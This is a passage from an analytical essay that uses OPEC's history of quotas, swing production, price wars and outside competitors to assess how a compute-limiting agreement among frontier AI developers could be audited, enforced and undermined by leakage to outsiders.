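Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started working inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

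Rivals learn much less from this than the evaluators do. Anthropic gives compute as an example of information it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. In November METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

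Such secrecy would probably hinder a compute audit less than a risk assessment. Members of a consortium would need to know whether a developer held 200 units of compute or 220, and an auditor could report that without naming the developer's suppliers or projects. But the members would have to trust the auditor.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing a month before the evaluators moved in, but Anthropic still controls their access. A consortium could reduce this problem by hiring auditors jointly and making their access a condition of membership. It would also need to prevent members from voting out an auditor whose figures they disliked, since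 OPEC+ can vote out its sources.

### What each unit would measure, and whom it would favor

An allowance could limit spending, power, chips or operations, and the choice would affect the inspectors' work and each developer's share. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had to divide an allowance in proportion to their positions in 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and its last column is inferred.

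| Unit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute spending during 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 29% | Invoices and contracts |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 42% | Electricity meters |
| Computing power at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 41% | Chip inventories and specifications |

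Anthropic would do much worse if the consortium measured spending. Its compute may have grown mainly toward the end of the year, so its annual bill would understate how much it had by December, and it may also pay less for its chips. But spending is fairly visible. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

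But the amount of compute a spending limit allowed would change with prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so the same money would have rented about 23% less compute. A spending limit would also favor Google, which makes its own chips, over developers that pay a cloud company's profit margin.

An inspector with access to the data centers could easily count the chips, but chips differ too much for the count to be very informative. The next table gives approximate figures from Epoch AI's model for two Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium2.

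| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Power per chip, in watts | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 | 688 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 | 754 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,211 |

Under a limit on the number of chips, a developer using GB200s would have almost four times the computing power of one using Trainium2s. Under a limit on electrical power, it would have about 60% more. Either rule would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage at the end of 2025, when Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of its capacity. A limit in H100-equivalents would remove most of this difference, but the developers would have to agree on conversion rates. Epoch AI bases its rates on the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform in theory, and real performance may differ.

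Inspectors can count chips on a visit, but to check a limit on operations performed, they would need the company's records of what those chips did. Such a limit would also let developers accumulate idle chips. The EU's AI Act measures single training runs in operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that the law presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

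Every unit would need a definition as careful as OPEC's definition of crude oil. A power limit, for example, could apply to a whole data center or only to its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a site draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much power as its computers do, so the computers at a site drawing 100 megawatts might draw from 59 to 91 megawatts.

Developers would also have to decide whose allowance covers the compute used to run their models on a cloud company's own service. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Including it might raise that total by up to 25%, or more than 400,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI would probably want to include it when the consortium set baselines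 and exclude it when inspectors checked compliance.

Electrical power is probably the easiest unit to start with, because meters record it and outsiders can roughly check the readings against satellite images. But a power limit would become looser as chips improved. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI got about 34% more computing power from each watt every year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, if a consortium let its members double their power use in a year, their computing power could grow 2.7-fold.

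## Who would hold back when others did not?

An accurate meter can show that a developer has exceeded its allowance, but the group's total stays too high until that developer or another one cuts back. In OPEC, Saudi Arabia has often cut back for the others. As swing producer, it produced whatever they left:

swing producer's output = group target − everyone else's output

In March 1983 the other members' quotas added up to 12.5 million barrels a day, which left 5.0 million for Saudi Arabia under the ceiling of 17.5 million. If the others exceeded their quotas by 10%, they would produce 13.75 million, and Saudi output would have to fall by 25%, to 3.75 million. If buyers also wanted 1 million barrels a day less at OPEC's price, Saudi output would have to fall to 2.75 million.

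Offsetting other producers' excess output can be expensive. In the market with five equal producers, each has a quota of 10 units and earns a profit of 500 by keeping to it. If four of them produce 11 units each and the fifth acts as the swing producer, cutting its output to 6 to keep the total at 50, the price stays at 60. The four then earn 550 each, and the swing producer earns 300. If the four exceed their quotas by about 11% and the swing producer still offsets the excess, it earns only 278, the same as if the agreement had collapsed.

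The swing producer would do better to ignore the target and produce its own quota of 10. The price would fall to 56, and the producer would earn 460. Swinging makes more sense in the oil market, where Saudi Arabia is much larger than the other OPEC members and buyers barely reduce their consumption when the price rises, so a small cut raises the price a lot. But even there, swinging stops being worthwhile if the others take enough of the swing producer's sales.

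### Saudi Arabia gives up the role

Saudi output fell from more than 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to 2.4 million in August 1985, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Oil & Gas Journal's *The price of oil and OPEC* reports that about 60% of the country's capacity was idle by then.

Carnegie calls most of the other members free riders, which is a little harsh. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) found that nearly every member cut its output by at least 20% between 1979 and 1985, although war accounts for the cuts in Iran and Iraq. Kuwait's output fell by almost 60%, Libya's by almost half, and Saudi Arabia's by more than 60%, from a much higher level.

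*The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards* (Griffin and Neilson, 1994) concludes that Saudi Arabia stopped acting as the swing producer in the summer of 1985, when its profits dropped below what it could expect if every producer acted for itself. In the example, the swing producer reaches that point when it earns less than 278.

The Saudis regained customers through netback pricing. They charged refiners whatever the refined products sold for, minus the costs of refining and transport, which guaranteed refiners a profit even if oil prices collapsed. *Saudi Arabia Oil Policy* (Fattouh and Sen, 2015) explains that refiners therefore processed as much crude as they could, and the resulting glut of fuel pulled the crude price down.

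At first, Saudi production only returned to roughly the country's quota of 4.35 mb/d, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis, tired of being fall guys, get serious about oil price war*. The kingdom could start a price war without breaking its quota, because it had been producing less than the quota allowed to make room for other producers. Its output later reached 6.2 mb/d, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All*. The average oil price fell from $28 a barrel in 1985 to $14 in 1986, MERIP reports.

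Saudi Arabia lost little revenue when the price halved because it had been selling so little that it had room to raise its output. At 2.4 million barrels a day and $28 a barrel, it would have earned about $67 million a day, and at 5 million barrels a day and $14, about $70 million. A member that couldn't raise its output lost half its revenue.

This punishment cost the countries imposing it little unless the oil price fell too far. In Gately's simulations, Saudi Arabia and its closest neighbors earned about as much in 1986 at $18 a barrel as at $26, but almost 20% less at $10. By July 1986 the price was $12, and Gately thought they would gain by cutting output even if no one else did.

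OPEC agreed on new quotas, with a target price of $18 a barrel, far below the price before the war. The Saudi royal family wanted higher prices and dismissed Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the oil minister behind the drive for market share, for that reason, according to Offshore Engineer's *OPEC and how it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes*. By 1988 some members were overproducing again, and the Saudis raised output again to punish them.

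Griffin and Neilson think Saudi Arabia had by then switched to a tit-for-tat strategy, punishing excessive cheating. As Fattouh and Sen describe it, the kingdom matched the cheats barrel for barrel, but tolerated smaller breaches as long as it still earned more than it would without an agreement.

### A role that is hard to leave

Saudi ministers renounced the swing role in 1987 and again in 1998, when Ali Naimi said the country had abandoned it "once and for all". The Reuters columnist John Kemp argues that in practice Saudi Arabia can't avoid it. Other producers and traders have continued to expect Saudi cuts, and the kingdom has sometimes made them.

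Brent crude, the main international benchmark, still traded at $100 a barrel in early September 2014. On 27 November OPEC decided not to cut output, and by mid-January the price had fallen by more than $30. Fattouh and Sen attribute the sharp drop to traders realizing that OPEC would not rescue the market.

Saudi Arabia probably did not want the collapse in oil prices, since its oil minister had called $100 a fair price in May. Iraq, Iran, Venezuela, Russia and Mexico were unwilling or unable to join a production cut, and the Saudis feared that these countries and American shale producers would replace any oil the kingdom withheld. With more than $700 billion in foreign assets, Saudi Arabia could also tolerate low prices for longer than most exporters.

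The price war of March 2020 began when Russia refused to join a deeper cut as the pandemic reduced demand. OPEC+ lifted its production limits, and Saudi Arabia and Russia competed for customers. Some analysts called the price war collective suicide, but Halff (2020), in *Saudi-Russia oil war is a game theory masterstroke*, defended it as a rational strategy for a large, low-cost producer. In April OPEC+ agreed on its largest cut ever. The price war may have helped bring Russia back, but the collapse in demand would have put heavy pressure on Russia anyway.

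Saudi Arabia then began holding back oil again. In 2023–24, it and seven other countries, including Russia and the UAE, voluntarily cut 2.2 million barrels a day more than their formal quotas required, according to S&P Global. CEESA's *OPEC+ Calls Time on Output Cuts* points out that countries producing well below their capacity, such as the UAE, were frustrated that Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia overproduced with few consequences.

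### Was the 2025 increase a punishment?

The eight countries began to reverse these cuts in April 2025, then announced an increase for May three times as large as planned. Delegates told Smith, MacDonald and colleagues (2025, *OPEC+ shocks market with plans to boost oil supply, driving down prices*) that the aim was to lower prices and punish members that had exceeded their quotas. The countries raised their targets by 411,000 barrels a day for each month from May to July.

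The official statement for June gave a different reason, "current healthy market fundamentals", according to Fortune. There was some evidence for this, as European oil stocks in May were almost 9% below their five-year average, The Daily Star reports. Officials also said Saudi Arabia wanted to recover market share and please President Trump, who had asked for cheaper oil, according to Fortune (2025).

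These motives are compatible, and Saudi Arabia had reason to prefer the explanation that made it look like it was enforcing the rules. It also benefited most from the higher targets. Between March and June it raised its output by 590,000 barrels a day, while no other member added more than 40,000, according to S&P Global. In September the eight agreed on another increase of 137,000 barrels a day, which analysts described to Fortune as a bid for market share. If punishment was the aim, it was mild compared with 1986, since Brent stayed around $70 for much of the summer.

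The countries that had exceeded their quotas responded unevenly. Their average overproduction since January 2024 fell from 305,000 barrels a day in April's compensation schedule to 252,000 in the next one, according to Argus Media. Higher targets would have reduced these figures even if no country had pumped less, but Iraq did pump 40,000 barrels a day less in June than in March. Kazakhstan's compliance got worse, and a lower oil price gave its government no new power over the foreign companies at its largest fields.

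### Spare capacity as a cushion and a threat

Saudi Arabia could raise its output so quickly because it had idle wells. The EIA defines spare capacity as production that a country can start within 30 days and sustain for at least 90. A country with spare capacity can replace some of the missing barrels when a war or a storm interrupts supply elsewhere. It can also threaten to flood the market, but MERIP adds that it needs enough money in reserve to survive the low prices it causes.

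Pierru, Smith and Zamrik (2018), in *OPEC's Impact on Oil Price Volatility*, estimated how much spare capacity stabilizes oil prices. They calculated what prices would have been from 2005 to 2014 if the holders of spare capacity had produced a constant share of their capacity, instead of adjusting output to offset surprises in supply and demand. They ran the calculation for Saudi Arabia alone and for a group of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, which together held 85% of OPEC's spare capacity.

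How much the adjustments reduced volatility depends on how buyers and other producers react to prices. If a 10% price rise reduces world demand by 0.3% within a month, the adjustments made prices 21–28% less volatile. If demand falls by only 0.1%, they made prices 60–69% less volatile. Prices must then change more to balance the market after a disruption, so each barrel that offsets a disruption prevents more volatility. Even in the more cautious case, monthly price changes would have had a standard deviation of at least 10.6% without the adjustments, compared with the actual 8.4%.

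A swing producer can also make things worse by misjudging how much oil the market needs. In Pierru and colleagues' model, it stabilizes the price only if:

variance of its errors < variance of new monthly shocks / (1 + persistence of shocks)

Persistence is the share of a shock that remains after a month. The estimate is about 0.97, so the variance of the errors must be less than about half the variance of the shocks.

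Two of the study's three authors worked at a research center in Riyadh. Others doubt that OPEC uses its spare capacity this way. The Cato Institute points out that Saudi, Kuwaiti and Emirati output varied about as much as American output over three decades, and infers that these countries lack spare capacity or don't use it. But a few large, deliberate changes may not show up in a thirty-year average. Smith, one of the three authors, had earlier found no sign of a consistent swing producer in data that ended in 2001. The later study covers different years, and Fattouh and Sen argue that Saudi behavior changes with market conditions.

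The UAE's departure in 2026 reduced both OPEC's spare capacity and its ability to deter cheating. The country had been holding back up to 1.45 mb/d, and according to The National, it plans to use that capacity once its exports can pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's deal is 1986 revisited* reports that in October 1986, OPEC officials expected Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi, the UAE's main oil producer, to respond to cheating by producing at full capacity. Saudi Arabia has now lost the UAE as a partner in that threat.

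Saudi Arabia will also find it more expensive to defend prices alone. Its government needs oil at about $90 a barrel to pay for its spending plans, according to DW's *Why UAE's OPEC exit is a blow to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Cutting output to support prices is therefore painful because the kingdom loses sales, and a price war is painful because it has to sell cheaply.

### Could a developer be the swing producer?

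If the invented consortium divides the total of 600 units in proportion to current compute, A gets 200 and the other four developers share 400. Suppose A, which now holds 100 units, promises to keep the total at 600 whatever the others do.

| Others exceed their allowances by | Others hold | A may hold | Change in A's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 200 | +100 |
| 10% | 440 | 160 | +60 |
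| 25% | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 40% | 560 | 40 | −60 |

When the others exceed their allowances by 25%, A can't grow at all, and beyond that it has to switch off chips it already uses. E couldn't take on this role even for small breaches, because its allowance is 40 units. If the other four exceeded theirs by 10%, they would hold 616 units, more than the total.

OpenAI is the nearest real counterpart to A. It held about 28% of the compute of the five largest frontier developers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates, while Saudi Arabia produced 36% of OPEC's oil in 1979–80. OpenAI may therefore be large enough for the role, but it would have much less reason to accept it. When Saudi Arabia cuts output, it earns more on each barrel it still sells. A developer that held back might earn somewhat more if computing power became scarce, but many of its customers could move to the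 rival that had exceeded its allowance.

Waiting is also more expensive with chips than with oil. The oil that Saudi Arabia left in the ground in 1985 was still there to sell later. But chips improve so quickly that a developer who left a chip idle for a year could then buy the same computing power for a third less than the chip had cost.

Google could hold back at lower cost, since it can rent chips to cloud customers instead of using them for its own models. But the limit would not cover that compute if those customers were outside the consortium.

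Any swing developer would also need to know how much compute the others held. If A relied on outside estimates that were 25% too high, it would think the others held 500 units when they held 400, and it would give up all its growth to offset a breach that hadn't happened.

### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was holding back on its own. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no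 security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay stops one training run while Anthropic's other research continues.

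The waiting period has a larger effect, provided Anthropic keeps to it for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. The group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Developers would lose little because they could keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

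These estimates come from a model of events that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that the results for the waiting period are very uncertain. The ranking of the two measures is easier to believe than the exact number of days, because researchers can still use their best AI systems when one training run is delayed, while a waiting period temporarily stops them from using the newest one.

Critics dispute whether the sacrifice is large, or even real. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its compute for later stages of training. Another replied that Anthropic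 was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would make the commitment a larger sacrifice.

Anthropic hasn't promised to offset its rivals' growth or to hold less compute, so it isn't acting as a swing producer. Amodei hopes that competition for staff and customers will spread responsible practices to other companies, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and thinks those practices are still far from adequate.

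In a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Stephen Downes quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is needed. The Saudis concluded much the same about cutting oil output alone, and insisted that others cut too.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared limit of this kind. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. If everyone kept to the limit, no single developer would have to make up for the others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could manipulate the score.

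### Would racing punish a cheat?

Saudi Arabia could also stop cutting its own output to offset other members' overproduction, and hurt every producer with lower prices. The closest equivalent in AI would be for developers that had kept to their limits to respond to a breach by expanding their own compute.

Suppose B builds 240 units instead of the 160 it is allowed. The total rises from 600 to 680, still 220 below the 900 originally planned. If the other four respond by also exceeding their allowances by 50%, they add those 220 units, which cancels the rest of the reduction.

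If the other developers respond to B's expansion by expanding too, B gains nothing over them. The threat of this response might therefore deter B if it cares mainly about being ahead. The others may well carry out the threat, because expanding would also serve their commercial interests. In this respect it is more credible than the threat of a Saudi price war, which costs Saudi Arabia money once the price falls far enough. But if the threat fails to deter B, carrying it out creates the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. An oil price war at least gives consumers cheaper fuel, while an AI race could harm people who have no say in the agreement.

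Oil producers can also end a price war by cutting output again, as OPEC did in 1986 and 2020. Developers could switch off their extra chips but couldn't undo the research they had done with them. If they had already released a more dangerous model for anyone to download, they couldn't recall it.

Saudi Arabia could also retaliate quickly because its wells were ready, while a developer without spare chips might need many months to obtain and install them. The developer could keep idle chips as a deterrent, but these would add to the compute overhang, and the other members would have to trust that it was holding them only to punish cheating.

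A milder response would be to expand only as much as necessary. The AI Futures Project recommends something similar between countries. Lifland writes that if China refused an international slowdown and seemed determined to race, the US should resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Companies that kept to the agreement could likewise match only part of a cheater's extra growth, though they might disagree about how large a lead they could safely allow.

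They could also leave their own allowances unchanged and make B compensate. If the total doubled again the following year, to 1,200 units, B's share would be 320. B would already have 240, so it could add only 80 units instead of 160, which would bring the group back to its target. B would still have had 80 extra units for a year, and it would keep whatever it had learned from them.

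## What happens when producers outside the agreement expand?

The other developers can ask B to make up for its breach because B signed the agreement, but they have no such claim on a company that never joined. OPEC has faced outside competitors for fifty years, and it helped create them. When it holds back oil to raise the price, producers elsewhere also earn more, which they can spend on new wells.

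### How a high price pays for competitors

In the market with five equal producers, each member makes 10 units at a cost of 10 per unit and sells them for 60 each. Suppose outsiders could supply another 10 units from difficult fields at a cost of 45 per unit, 30 to develop the fields and 15 to run them. Without a cartel, the price would be about 26.7 and nobody would develop these fields. At a price of 60, the outsiders would earn a profit of 15 per unit.

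Once the outside producers' extra oil reaches the market, the price falls to 50 and each member's profit drops from 500 to 400. The members could push the price back to 60 by cutting their output to 8 units each, but each would still earn only 400. They do best by cutting to 9 units each, which raises the price to 55 and each member's profit to 405.

The members would have done better to keep the outsiders from investing. If each member had made 13 units from the start, the price would have been 45, the outsiders would have had nothing to gain by investing, and each member would have earned 455. Lowering the price later doesn't work as well, because the outsiders have already paid for their wells and will keep pumping as long as the price covers their running cost of 15. Even if the agreement collapsed, the price would fall only to 25, which is still above that cost.

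### Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea

Oil cost about $3 a barrel before Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, about $12 a few months later, and over $30 after the Iranian revolution of 1979. OPEC had no quotas yet, but its members had taken control of their prices and kept them high for several years. The table gives approximate crude output, in million barrels a day, for three of the regions that expanded.

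| Region | 1973 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Mexico | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| North Sea (Britain and Norway) | under 0.1 | 3.3 |

Companies had made some of the discoveries before prices rose, including Alaska's giant Prudhoe Bay field in 1968 and several large North Sea fields by 1971. But oil was expensive to produce in these places, and the higher prices made it much more attractive to build the platforms and pipelines. Governments also wanted oil that no embargo could cut off. The US Congress approved the Alaskan pipeline in November 1973, a month after the embargo began, and the pipeline opened in 1977.

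OPEC's share of world crude output fell from just over half in 1973 to about 30% in 1985. The world produced slightly less oil in 1985 than in 1973, so producers outside OPEC replaced almost every barrel OPEC lost. The three regions in the table gained about half as much as OPEC lost, and the Soviet Union and other producers gained most of the rest. Within OPEC, Saudi Arabia lost the most output because it acted as swing producer.

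### American shale

Shale oil is oil trapped in dense rock, which drillers release by fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. The technique became widespread in the United States around 2010, and for most of the next four years oil sold for about $100 a barrel or more. OPEC's restraint, Asian demand and the war in Libya all contributed to this price. The high price and cheap credit helped the drillers. American crude output rose from about 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 13.7 million in 2025.

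The price collapse that began in 2014 cut American output by roughly 1 mb/d, but by 2018 output had passed its earlier peak. Drillers had learned to get more oil from each well, and they kept that knowledge when the price fell. ANI's *US Crude Oil Production Hits Record 13.6M bpd* (2026) reports that output set a record in 2025 despite lower prices. It says that the EIA attributes the record to more productive and efficient drilling, and that the Permian Basin, the largest shale region, supplied 48% of the total.

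OPEC's share of world oil output was about the same in 2016 as in 2010, roughly 40%, because demand was growing and OPEC had chosen to defend its market share instead of the price. Its share then fell to 35% by 2025, after years of production cuts. Growth in shale production doesn't explain the whole decline, since Qatar, Ecuador and Angola left OPEC during those years and their output no longer counts toward its share.

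The Iran war makes OPEC's share in 2026 a poor measure of outside competition. According to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the war kept 10.9 mb/d of Middle Eastern production off the market in May and 4.8 mb/d in September. World supply in October was 2.9 mb/d lower than a year earlier, according to IEA figures reported in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

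The war offers a rough test of how fast outside producers respond to a shortage. The EIA expects oil to average $96 a barrel in 2026, 39% more than in 2025. But it expects American output to grow by only about 1.5% in 2026, to 13.9 million barrels a day, and by another 3% in 2027. Companies may be holding back because they expect the high price to end with the war. They would probably drill more if investors trusted a cartel to keep the price high.

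American oil output has kept rising. It reached a record 14.03 mb/d in the week ending 13 November 2026, according to Charter'97's *The U.S. Set A New Record For Daily Oil Production* (2026). Brazil's output passed 4 mb/d for the first time in late 2025. Guyana, which produced no oil before December 2019, was pumping about 0.9 mb/d by then. Neither country has an OPEC+ quota.

### Bringing outsiders in

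OPEC can respond to growing supply from other producers by recruiting them. On 30 November 2016 its members agreed to cut their output by about 1.2 million barrels a day. Ten days later Russia, Kazakhstan, Mexico and several other producers promised to cut another 0.56 million, including 0.3 million from Russia. The wider group, known as OPEC+, gave quotas or targets to countries that would otherwise have gained from OPEC's cuts.

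OPEC+ could recruit only producers whose governments were willing to sign. The largest outsider, the United States, has many private oil companies, and its government doesn't set how much they produce. Brazil joined a consultative forum of OPEC+ in 2025 without accepting a quota.

The larger group controls more of the market, but it has also been harder to hold together, with more governments to satisfy and more quotas to enforce. Russia's refusal to cut further started a price war in March 2020. The next month, Mexico delayed the record pandemic cut for days, until the others let it reduce output by 0.1 mb/d instead of 0.4. Mexico still attends OPEC+ discussions but doesn't follow the quotas, according to Petroleum Economist. Kazakhstan became one of the worst overproducers.

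In May 2026, the non-OPEC countries with quotas produced 12.73 mb/d, more than the 11.66 mb/d from OPEC's own members with quotas, mainly because the war had blocked exports from the Gulf. The non-OPEC countries were about 6% below their combined limit, but only because low output elsewhere offset Kazakhstan's overproduction. Petroleum Economist attributes the low output of smaller producers such as Bahrain and Sudan to infrastructure problems, declining fields and political instability. Those countries might not have produced much more even if they had stayed out of the agreement.

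Members can also leave OPEC and expand, as the UAE has. It produced 3.92 mb/d in September 2026, 0.47 mb/d more than its May quota, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The IEA estimated September output at 4.4 mb/d, although the UAE's national oil company disputes the data. Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd* reports that the IEA expects output above 5 mb/d in 2027.

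### Who AI's outsiders would be

A consortium of the five largest frontier developers would start with a smaller share of its market than the 59% that OPEC+ had in 2022. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these five together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Its later central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if new chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six.

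Smaller AI developers use some of the compute outside the consortium, and other companies use some to run models they didn't train. A lot goes to AI that has little to do with frontier models, such as recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics. Much of this compute therefore doesn't compete with the consortium today. But most of it is general-purpose chips that their owners could use for language models if that paid better.

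Cloud companies would be especially important outsiders, because they own the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. They could rent those chips to someone else or use them to train their own models. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, but thinks it could be a lot.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that a model is open-weight if its developer publishes its core parameters, so that anyone can download, run and build on it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the Chinese startup Moonshot's model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as well as models from its Chinese rivals Xiaomi and DeepSeek, on an index of several tests.

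*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

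Other measures give a larger gap. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning their open models to the public tests. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have better models that they haven't released. The true gap is therefore probably more than three months, but still short compared with the dozen years over which OPEC lost its market in the first wave.

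Open weights also let an outsider catch up without a large stock of chips. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Once the weights of Moonshot's model are public, any company with a small cluster can run it, whereas an oil importer can't copy Guyana's oil field.

### How much of the restraint would leak away?

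In the invented example, the five developers had planned to hold 900 units and agree to hold 600, so they forgo 300. The chip makers can offer those chips to somebody else. If outsiders buy 60% of them, or 180 units, the world's compute falls by only 120. The 60% is the leakage, the part of the members' restraint that growth among outsiders cancels:

reduction in world compute = members' restraint × (1 − leakage)

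| Leakage | Extra chips that outsiders buy | Reduction in world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 |
| 30% | 90 | 210 |
| 60% | 180 | 120 |
| 100% | 300 | 0 |

If outsiders had also planned to hold 900 units, which is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the five leading developers' share, the world would have 1,680 units instead of 1,800. Members would have given up a third of their planned compute to reduce the world total by less than 7%.

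Leakage depends on how buyers and chip makers respond to the lower demand. Suppose that for each 1% drop in the price of chips, outsiders buy 18 more units and chip makers produce 12 fewer. The price then has to fall by 10% before the market absorbs the 300 units, with outsiders buying 180 more and makers producing 120 fewer. In general:

leakage = outsiders' response / (outsiders' response + chip makers' response)

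When chips are scarce and factories are at full capacity, makers have little reason to produce fewer, so leakage is close to 100%. That was probably the situation in 2026, when rental prices rose by about 30%. Epoch AI thinks growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause, so a limit on those two companies would have freed chips that others were already waiting for. Over several years, makers could respond to weaker demand by building fewer factories, which would reduce leakage.

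Outsiders would benefit from an AI agreement in two ways. They could buy chips more cheaply because members would be buying fewer, whereas OPEC's cuts help outside producers by raising the price of oil. They could also win customers that members no longer had the compute to serve. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) already predicts that companies will use more open models for repetitive tasks, and that this success will attract investment in more specialized and efficient ones. A compute cap on the leading closed developers would probably strengthen that trend.

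Who gets the chips matters as much as how many they get. If a single developer with 20 units bought all 180, it would hold 200, the same as A, the largest member. If hundreds of companies used the chips to recommend videos or design proteins, the agreement would still slow the development of the most capable models. If a buyer was less careful than the members, the agreement could increase the danger even while reducing the world's total compute.

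The consortium's share could shrink quickly. Suppose the five real developers only doubled their compute in a year when the world's compute would otherwise have tripled, as it did in 2025. Their share would fall from 38% to between 25% and 29%, depending on leakage. Without a limit, their share could well have risen. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than everyone else, and use about 80% within five years.

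### Would slower leaders slow their followers?

The leakage figures cover chips, but developers also need to know how to use them, and followers learn a lot from the leaders. Followers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), adopt algorithms that the leaders discovered, or steal the models themselves, so they have less to copy if the leaders slow down.

The AI Futures Project argues for slowing American developers even if China refuses to join in. It estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that China would take around a year to catch up if the US halted. This suggests that China would move more slowly on its own, at roughly a third to two-thirds of its current pace.

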